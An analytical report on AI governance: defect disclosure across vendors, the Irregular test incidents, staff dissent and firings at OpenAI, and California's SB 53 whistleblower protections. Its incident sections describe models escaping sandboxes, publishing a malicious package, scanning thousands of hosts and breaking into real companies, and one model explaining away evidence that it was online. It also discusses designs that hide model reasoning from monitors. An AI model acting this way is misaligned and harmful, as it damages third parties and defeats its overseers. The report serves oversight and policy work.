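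Flaws can also pass through several companies that have no contract with each other. Hackers broke into Mercor, a vendor that recruits people to give feedback on AI, through an open-source tool called LiteLLM, according to Tom's Hardware. Another group then used leaked details of Anthropic's file systems and naming habits to guess where Anthropic hosted its restricted model Claude Mythos online. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor. A rule like Article 25 would have done little about LiteLLM's role in the breach, since it exempts most suppliers of free open-source tools.

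### From the deployer back to the developer

A teacher might be the first to see the tutoring product explain something dangerous. If the product were a high-risk system, Article 26 would require the school to stop using it and to tell the software company and the authorities that it may present a risk. After a serious incident, the school would have to tell the software company immediately, before telling anyone else.

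The Act doesn't as clearly require the software company to tell the developer of the underlying model about a defect. The company could add its own filter and not report the problem, which would protect the pupils using its software but leave the developer's other customers exposed. Nuclear plant operators create the same problem when they find that a defect in a part is harmless in their own use and don't tell the supplier.

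Privacy concerns can also hinder defect reporting. The developer may need the full conversation to reproduce a fault, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that logging users' data raises privacy concerns and that removing names may not fully protect people.

Defect reports for conventional software have a better-established route. During the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, which OpenAI was running internally. OpenAI reported the flaw privately to that company and worked with it on a fix.

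### Private notice with a deadline

OpenAI was following a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the two publish the details on an agreed date. A deadline keeps the maker from suppressing the report. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the fix.

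This works less well for AI models. A developer can block one wording of a dangerous request without removing the underlying weakness, so it may be unclear whether the flaw is fixed. A method of bypassing one model's safeguards may also work on a competitor's, and the agreed 90 days could run out before the competitor hears about it.

Longpre and colleagues proposed an AI version in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), with three main parts:

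- Researchers would use a standard report form, covering matters such as the system's version, how to reproduce the flaw and which policy it breaks.
- Developers would run disclosure programmes with a legal safe harbour, a promise not to punish or sue people who follow agreed rules for good-faith research.
- A coordination centre would distribute reports to every developer, supplier or agency that the flaw might affect.

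The third part matters most for a supply chain, because a researcher can't know who else uses the same component. Companies have adopted only pieces of the proposal. Some reporting systems already coordinate with others, but Longpre and colleagues were still proposing a common form in 2026. Legal safe harbours were also still a recommendation in January 2026, when *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) called on policymakers and developers to create them. The paper's proposed protection would depend on following good practice, so that a careless tester couldn't use it to escape liability for damage.

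### An open internet connection at Irregular

Irregular, a security company, tests models for several frontier developers before release. In one type of test, a "capture-the-flag" exercise, the model must break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The models run with reduced safeguards, so the tests depend heavily on containment.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude's prompt described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but that the environment had a live connection. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and said that neither company had known about the connection.

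In one exercise, Irregular had also given its fictional target a name that matched a real domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it in four runs. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.

Three other developers' models broke into real systems during Irregular's tests.

| Developer | What its models did | When it learned | When it disclosed |
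|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into the systems of three organisations, and more systems in a January test found later | 24 July, from its own review; August for the January test | 30 July; 9 September |
| OpenAI | Exploited a real website that shared the fictional target's name | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | Exploited a security flaw in another company's service | Late July, according to Irregular | 5 August |
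| Google | Broke into three companies' systems in May | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September |

OpenAI (2026) gives the OpenAI dates, and *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) gives Meta's statement. *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* (The Business Times) reports that Google confirmed its case after a newspaper report. On the same day, Irregular said that all four developers' breaches were part of one issue and that it had told the developers in late July.

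### How one customer's discovery reached the others

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, only because OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. It found three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular on 27 July. That notice led Irregular to tell OpenAI on 29 July about another break-in by OpenAI's models.

Anthropic's discovery reached the other customers, and the first known warning took only two days. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* supports this account, since it says the company contained the problem after working with one customer. But nobody has published a contract term that required the warning. The warning also depended on Irregular, because only Irregular knew who all the customers were.

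Each customer could easily have missed the problem alone. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a developer with 10,000 runs would have only about a 35% chance of having any break-ins to find. This estimate is rough because four of the six runs came from the same exercise. Still, finding no break-ins in its own records would have given a developer little reason to think the environment was sealed.

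Irregular also found detection hard. Its logs were full of attacks because the models had been told to carry them out, and it said the break-ins usually came after hundreds of steps. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec said Irregular should have solved this problem before selling its services. When Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three organisations that were broken into, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

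Public disclosure took much longer than the private warnings. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google did not think the hacks required public disclosure. Google may well have been legally right, since the Hugging Face break-in fell below California's threshold on similar facts. Google also said it had told the three affected companies and notified the authorities, so the people most at risk knew. But Anthropic had found its own cases because a competitor went public. By waiting seven weeks to disclose the hacks publicly, Google gave other developers and testing contractors less reason to look for similar cases of their own.

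### One fault or several?

Irregular said in its August account that the problem came from a single evaluation scenario and that the disclosures did not describe "materially separate incidents". Anthropic had said that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario.

| Anthropic's model | What led to the break-in |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | The fictional target shared its name with a real company. |
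| Mythos 5 | The model published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it, and one leaked credentials that the model then used. |
| Internal research model | It couldn't reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others online, and broke into one. |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, tried to stop, and broke into another organisation's machine when the command to stop failed. |

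An open internet connection made all four incidents possible, but the name clash explains only the first of them, along with OpenAI's case. Google's model also attacked a company with the same name, and it reached the other two through credentials it found while searching for that name. Irregular said Meta's case involved the same environment issue, but the public statements don't describe the exercise. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, rightly told The Record that a shared root cause does not make several events one incident.

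The Opus 4.6 case also involved a fault at Anthropic, whose misconfigured testing software caused the command to stop to fail, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. The model tried to give up seven more times. This happened in January, six months before anyone noticed that Irregular's tests could reach the internet. Anthropic's first search missed the case, and staff found the transcripts only in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

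Some incidents from the same period had different causes. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face by breaking out of their sandbox. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access in a test where models from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond their permitted targets. The Institute spotted that activity on 28 July and contained it in about an hour, but didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August.

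Who needs a warning depends on whether the defect lay in the test environment or in the models. If only Irregular's environment was at fault, Irregular's customers need to know. If the models were also too willing to attack real systems, other people using those models with reduced safeguards need to know too. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) treats the case largely as a failure of supplier management. In July, Anthropic similarly called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

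By September, Anthropic had changed its mind, finding that Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When staff reran parts of the test with clearer signs of this, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Those results may not carry over to real networks, but they suggest the open connection was not the only defect. Irregular had the logs, but only Anthropic could run most of these tests on its models.

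### Why warnings get stuck

Confidentiality is the most obvious obstacle. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside testers work under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and developers can influence whether and when results come out. On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It later said that it had already told Google by then. A week after the refusal, Irregular said it had waited for public comments "from all relevant customers", but Google's came five weeks later.

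Testers have good reasons to protect a customer's unreleased model, but Irregular could have warned the public that the connection had been open, and for how long, without naming anyone. Outsiders would then have known what to look for while the affected developers prepared their own statements.

It is hard to keep blame out of defect reports between companies. Meta attributed its case to Irregular's misconfiguration. Irregular blamed "human oversight" for the name clash and said that setup needed clearer communication, which puts some responsibility on customers too. Each company has reason to word its account carefully, because an admission could matter in a lawsuit. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is a sensible way to get them done but doesn't settle who should pay for the damage.

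Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no full list of users to warn, and they can't withdraw copies or force an update. A public notice is the only way to reach every user, but attackers can read it too. The AI Act also exempts developers of many open-weight models from having to give documentation to companies that build on the models, unless the models pose systemic risk. Pardesi and Dey report that US officials planned to leave open-weight models out of a voluntary federal testing scheme.

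Even private warnings can leak details of an unfixed flaw. Suppose each recipient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is about 1% with ten recipients and 63% with 1,000. The developer of the weapons filter could reduce this risk by telling deployers to send certain conversations for human review, and withholding the exact requests that get past the filter until it has a fix. But deployers still need enough detail to act on the warning and test their own products.

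This was less of a problem in Irregular's case because the company had closed the connection before the first disclosure. Anthropic still withheld most transcripts at first to protect the organisations its models had attacked. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how to share such evidence, so they don't have to negotiate terms during an emergency.

### What developers have agreed to share

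The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so all four developers in the Irregular case had signed. Deployers and testing contractors were not part of the agreement. Neither Anthropic's July post nor OpenAI's August post mentions the Forum, and OpenAI learned of its own case from Irregular. The members may have exchanged details privately, so outsiders can't tell whether the agreement helped.

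OpenAI said in August that it would review how outside testers notify it of incidents and escalate them. In September it acknowledged that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, and promised a framework. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has backed calls for common reporting standards, according to Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out*.

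Anthropic has gone further on prevention. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists practices it has asked outside organisations to commit to if they test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. They should normally run tests without internet access, check the isolation each time, state what is in scope and monitor every run. If a model goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. The published list doesn't require this person to tell Anthropic, the testing organisation's other customers or whoever the model attacked.

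## How can staff of AI companies dissent inside the company?

Two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter that twenty House Democrats sent OpenAI on 29 October 2026, which cites The New York Times. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

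If the exchange happened this way, the two employees did what most companies would want by taking a specific worry to people who could act on it. But the answer they got was about the schedule. A recorded dissent would have shown who decided that the monitoring was good enough, and why.

### The exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to disparage it, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, said he gave up equity so he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Once the terms became public, OpenAI said it would drop the clause and release most former employees from it.

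On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* reprints it. The signatories asked companies to make four commitments:

- They would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that people had already earned.
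- They would give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline met only part of the second request because its reports went to the company. The fourth request was the hardest for any company to accept, because an employee and an employer can easily disagree about whether the other routes have failed.

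Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) criticised the signatories for giving few details of what they had seen. The complaint was fair, but signatories bound by confidentiality agreements could not safely give many details, which was partly why they wrote the letter.

Members of Congress also questioned OpenAI about whistleblowing that summer. A letter published by Senator Schatz's office noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have whistleblower channels and strict rules against retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI had the same. Warren and Trahan asked for details of its whistleblower protections, citing a gap between the company's public comments and its reported actions.

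In 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports employees who report dangers, began campaigning for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for staff who deal with catastrophic risks, so Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI probably need one as well as OpenAI. But outsiders can't judge how a company treats disagreement without seeing the rules for its channel.

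Some AI companies have published at least part of their internal reporting procedures. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy to the officer in charge of it, and a route to the board if the complaint was about that officer. The procedure covered only breaches of that one policy, so an engineer who thought the policy itself was too weak would have had no breach to report.

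### What OpenAI promises its staff

The 12 January version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) covers employees, interns, agency workers and anyone else who provides services to the company. It treats AI safety concerns differently from misconduct.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | A breach of the law or company policy, or a health and safety risk at work | A good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society |
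| Where staff can take it | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, security or the anonymous Integrity Line | Preferably normal discussions at work, but Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time |
| What the reviewers try to find out | Whether someone broke the law or a policy | Whether the right people are making the decision with enough information |
| Time for a first reply | The company aims for 2 business days | None stated |
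| Time for an update | 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | None stated, but Compliance tells the person when the review has ended |
| Role of the board | Compliance may notify its Audit Committee | Compliance may escalate the concern to its Safety and Security Committee |

The policy's definition of a safety concern is admirably broad. It gives "insufficient mitigations" as an example, which would cover the engineer's worry about the leaky weapons filter. The Integrity Line also lets people exchange messages with Compliance anonymously. But if only four people have seen the filter's results in the less common language, a useful report about those results will reveal who wrote it.

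An employee who reports a colleague for falsifying expenses should hear back within 30 days, but the company has set no deadline for answering one who reports the filter. It could promise a first answer to safety reports within 30 days without promising to resolve them by then, since safety questions can take longer and reasonable people disagree about them.

Reviewers also focus more on how a decision was made than on the decision itself. If Compliance and its experts conclude that the appropriate people were involved, they can end the review. Under the policy, staff who have lost an argument are asked to consider whether the decision was made with good intentions, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If it was, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong."

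That advice is sensible for most disagreements, because a company can't reopen every decision someone dislikes. But it would have worked badly before the Challenger launch, when a manager who believed everyone had been heard could have answered yes to all three questions.

Compliance may send a concern up to senior leaders, to OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the committee is supposed to have an effective right of approval that includes halting a model's release. But the policy gives employees no right to appeal to the committee, and it doesn't require Compliance to give written reasons or to keep the objection with the release decision. Under the NRC's procedure for differing professional opinions, the person who objects gets the reasons and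 can appeal.

OpenAI tells staff that they may go to regulators, Congress or California's whistleblower hotline without warning the company. Its list of outside authorities leaves out independent safety organisations. Its examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure to third parties and "using non-approved communication channels".

### How OpenAI came to dismiss three safety researchers

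Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. They had helped write a 2025 paper urging AI companies to preserve the "chain of thought", the working notes that some models write before answering. People can read these notes for signs that a model is misbehaving.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes what happened next. In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

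By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak messaged him through OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI had some internal friction over how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property away from outsiders, while Korbak argued that METR would get too little access.

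On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI then began to look for a leak. It had another reason to worry about security around that time, since authorities had arrested a man for allegedly bugging its meetings, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

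Later that month, OpenAI's security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

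On 8 October the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* asks the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor models, protect open discussion of safety, and set clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations.

OpenAI responded publicly the next day in a statement that Financial Express reprinted in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company agreed that the industry should keep models monitorable and said it was still committed to embedding assessors, but it stood by the dismissals. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* includes more statements from both sides.

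| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | All three broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once. The company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. | The stated reasons were a pretext. OpenAI punished them for their work on safety. |
| Contact with outsiders | Signal was not an approved channel, though its use was not the only reason. The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator. | Talking to METR was Korbak's job. Balesni kept his managers informed. None of the three shared confidential information outside the company. |
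| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not the problem. | She had asked for its removal. She opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. |
| The explanation they received | The investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. The company generally keeps employment matters private. | They never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. |

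The three also say they were not the source of the article about Astra and don't know who was. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

### How well does each account hold up?

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's central claim because the company hasn't described the breach. It may have good reasons, since a detailed explanation could reveal the secret it was trying to protect, expose it to a lawsuit or harm the researchers further. The blogger thezvi, who is generally critical of OpenAI, accepts that explaining a dismissal has legal, ethical and practical obstacles. But a company with a weak case would have just as much reason to say little.

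The January policy supports part of OpenAI's account. It listed using unapproved channels as misconduct more than eight months before the dismissals, so the company did not invent that rule afterwards. Neither side has published evidence on whether OpenAI enforced it. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and the researchers wrote in their letter that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the METR investigation as the work went on. If other employees used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, the rule explains little about the dismissals.

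Because the messages were set to disappear, the researchers can't use them to show that they kept the company's secrets, and OpenAI can't use them to show the opposite unless it has copies or other evidence.

Like other critics, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) emphasizes that OpenAI dismissed the three two days after its president signed an accord that committed the company to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch and the two co-authors help AI whistleblowers, so they have a stake in the argument. I don't find the timing very telling, because the search for the leak had begun weeks earlier.

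Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI did not simply punish criticism. Korbak had written in public that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. But his dispute over METR's access was a more direct obstacle for management than a complaint on social media.

The public facts fit a clumsy leak investigation at least as well as a plan to silence three critics. Balesni wrote that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI told reporters it had found a "pattern of misconduct". If that is true, both explanations are wrong.

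The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They gave the company until 13 November to reply and asked it to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information.

### Earlier dismissals and the fear of another

Earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

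In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. She had warned that it would harm users and that safeguards against child exploitation weren't effective enough, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), an account of a Wall Street Journal report by the campaign group Demand Progress. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called this "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

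Outsiders cannot tell in any of these cases whether dissent led to the dismissal. Employees may not know either, and that uncertainty alone may keep some of them quiet. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. Wang wrote that people who did either "could be next", in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

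This is weak evidence of how widespread the fear is, because frightened colleagues are more likely than contented ones to contact someone who has just lost a job. OpenAI's statement that spirited safety debates happen there every day is no stronger as evidence, because people who keep silent don't take part in those debates.

A petition from before the dismissals asked the US government to slow the pace of AI development. Wang put the number of signatories at about 1,400, which she guessed was 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier companies. According to the researchers' letter, 394 were from OpenAI. These numbers give some idea of how many people were willing to take a position, but they don't show whether staff trust the Integrity Line, because signing alongside hundreds of colleagues is much safer than objecting alone to your manager's decision.

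A survey like the NRC's could ask staff directly. To be useful, it would have to include people outside the safety teams and report each company's results separately. Repeating the survey would help show whether an event like the October dismissals had changed anyone's mind.

### Can staff confide in the new assessors?

Independent evaluators inside a company could give employees another way to raise concerns. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give evaluators the kind of access employees have. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

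The terms were narrower than his pledge. Only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the internal chat system, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessors, that the assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

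Apollo also accepted limits on what it can publish. It can't use information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This right is valuable because it stops OpenAI from suppressing a claim unnoticed. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

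These arrangements are a poor channel for dissent, though they may work well for checking OpenAI's safety claims. An engineer who wanted to tell an assessor that her manager had ignored a dangerous result would probably have to let the company know she was talking to the assessor, just after three colleagues had lost their jobs in a dispute over contact with outsiders.

### What a written dissent could have settled

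If OpenAI had followed a procedure like the NRC's, Korbak could have filed an objection that METR needed more access, and Balesni could have filed one against models that hide their reasoning. Someone senior would have had to answer each objection in writing.

The dates and replies in those documents might have been more useful than proof that the researchers raised their concerns, which OpenAI already accepts. It has praised their "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas". If a manager had criticised Korbak's contact with METR in July, before any article about Astra, a court or a board member could see that the conflict was older than the leak. A reasoned and friendly reply would instead have helped OpenAI's case.

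Motive would still have been hard to prove, as it was for the NRC's Inspector General when dissenters' performance ratings fell. A file of objections also wouldn't have shown what the deleted messages contained, who spoke to The Information, or what OpenAI found wrong with Wang's conduct. To settle those points, someone independent would have to examine the company's evidence in confidence and hear the researchers' reply.

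A dissent procedure would have done far more for the two employees who warned about monitoring. It would have kept their objection on record with the decision to go ahead with the tests, and required an executive to write down why speed was worth the risk. METR's investigators could then have asked for that explanation in August.

Written permission might have helped Korbak and Balesni more than a written dissent. It could have named the outsiders they were allowed to talk to, the approved app and the subjects to avoid. Anthropic has adopted part of this idea in its agreement with METR. It told employees that they should share information with METR's staff, except in certain categories that it considers likely to leak. These categories include model architectures, so an Anthropic employee worried about a design that hides a model's reasoning might have to keep the details from METR.

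## What legal protection do AI workers have when they report?

A company can change or break its own rules on dissent, so an engineer who reports a danger to the authorities needs to know whether a court would help her if she lost her job over it. In most of the United States, that depends more on whether her employer has broken a law than on how dangerous the product is.

### A danger that breaks no law

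No single federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal law mostly protects private-sector staff who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, which seldom include AI dangers. Most states protect only people who report violations of the law. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, has this limit, but New York goes further.

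Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, give an example of what this leaves out. An internal test finds that users can talk a new model into planning and carrying out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under competitive pressure, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, releases the model and publicly misdescribes the test results. A prosecutor might find a crime in this after a disaster, but it is doubtful whether an employee who told a government agency in confidence before any disaster happened would have a remedy if the company fired her.

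Some workers have protection for reporting dangers as well as crimes. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, and railroad workers can report hazardous conditions. In 2025, California's SB 53 extended a similar protection to some AI workers.

### Which employees and which beliefs SB 53 covers

The worker provisions protect "covered employees" of frontier developers, meaning those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, finds this definition unclear. It might cover only staff who work on catastrophic risks, or it might also cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, because the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident.

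The wording gives some support to the broader reading. For incident reports, a theft of weights counts only if someone dies or is injured, but under the Labor Code sections the California Legislature added for workers, property damage is enough. A court may eventually have to decide how far the definition extends.

To be protected, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's rules, for example by ignoring its own safety framework or failing to report an incident. She can still be protected if she turns out to be wrong, as long as she had reasonable cause for her belief.

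Employees who aren't covered employees under SB 53 are also protected when they report breaches of it, because section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of the law. Being a covered employee therefore matters mainly when someone reports a danger that doesn't break the law.

California's SB 53 protects reports about a danger that breaks no law only if the danger meets the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. LawAI points out that, read literally, this threshold excludes a risk of 49 deaths, as well as hundreds of deaths spread across separate incidents. New York's whistleblower law can cover significant harm to one person. Few engineers could say with confidence whether a new kind of risk meets California's threshold, and those who are unsure may not report it.

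Bullock and Arnold wrote their example before SB 53 passed, but even under that law the employee could not be sure of protection. Tens of millions of dollars is far below the law's $1 billion threshold, although crippled infrastructure might meet its other threshold by injuring more than 50 people. SB 53 also covers a model's cyberattacks only if they lack meaningful human oversight, and in the example a person manipulates the model into attacking. The company's misleading statements would break SB 53 only if they concerned catastrophic risk or its compliance with its own safety framework.

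### Where a covered employee can take a report

SB 53 protects reports to four kinds of recipient: California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Employees can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. The law does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press or the public, even if the danger is imminent.

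Even a fully protected report can achieve little. According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and no federal authority has established that such dangers are its responsibility. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual summary of the worker reports the office has reviewed, which should give some idea of how many people use the law.

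A covered employee at a large frontier developer can also use the required anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a qualifying danger or violation. The developer must update her every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. OpenAI's January 2026 policy set no such timetable for safety concerns. Large developers must also share each report and their response with their officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses, at least once a quarter, even if a manager has already rejected the engineer's warning.

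An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. If her worry was honest but poorly supported, she could use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished her. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly bar companies from trying to identify who reported. The law also requires only a "reasonable" process, so in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, could run it.

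Frontier developers must tell covered employees about these rights, through notices at work or in writing every year. They also cannot make or enforce a contract that prevents a protected report, so an exit agreement like the one OpenAI used until 2024 could not lawfully stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General. SB 53 does not mention former employees, however, so it is less clear whether it protects someone who reports a danger only after leaving.

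### What happens if the company retaliates

Suppose a safety researcher tells the Attorney General in March about the weapons filter that fails in a less common language. In May the company fires her and says it did so because she sent work files through an unapproved app.

If she sues, she must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The report doesn't have to be the main reason, so an email in which her manager complains about it might be enough. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. That would be hard if colleagues used the same app and kept their jobs.

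She can ask for an injunction while the case continues, for example to get her job back. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider whether her treatment would make colleagues afraid to report. An appeal does not suspend the injunction. The company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct. In this example, that would start a new dispute about the app.

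If an employee sues and wins, a court can make the company pay her legal fees. The official fine is a much smaller threat, at most $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large frontier developer, takes in that much about every ten minutes. The main deterrent is therefore a lawsuit for damages, which depends on a dismissed employee being willing to sue her former employer.

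### What the late amendments removed

An earlier version of SB 53 also protected contractors, but late amendments to the bill removed them, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly (2025). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that these changes narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

Contractors often test frontier models for dangerous behaviour, so the change excluded people who are likely to see defects early. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is really an employee. She would have to risk reporting before knowing whether the court would agree.

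Another late amendment limited some kinds of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm. If an event of one of these kinds causes no harm, the company doesn't have to report it, so an employee can't report the company for breaking the incident rules.

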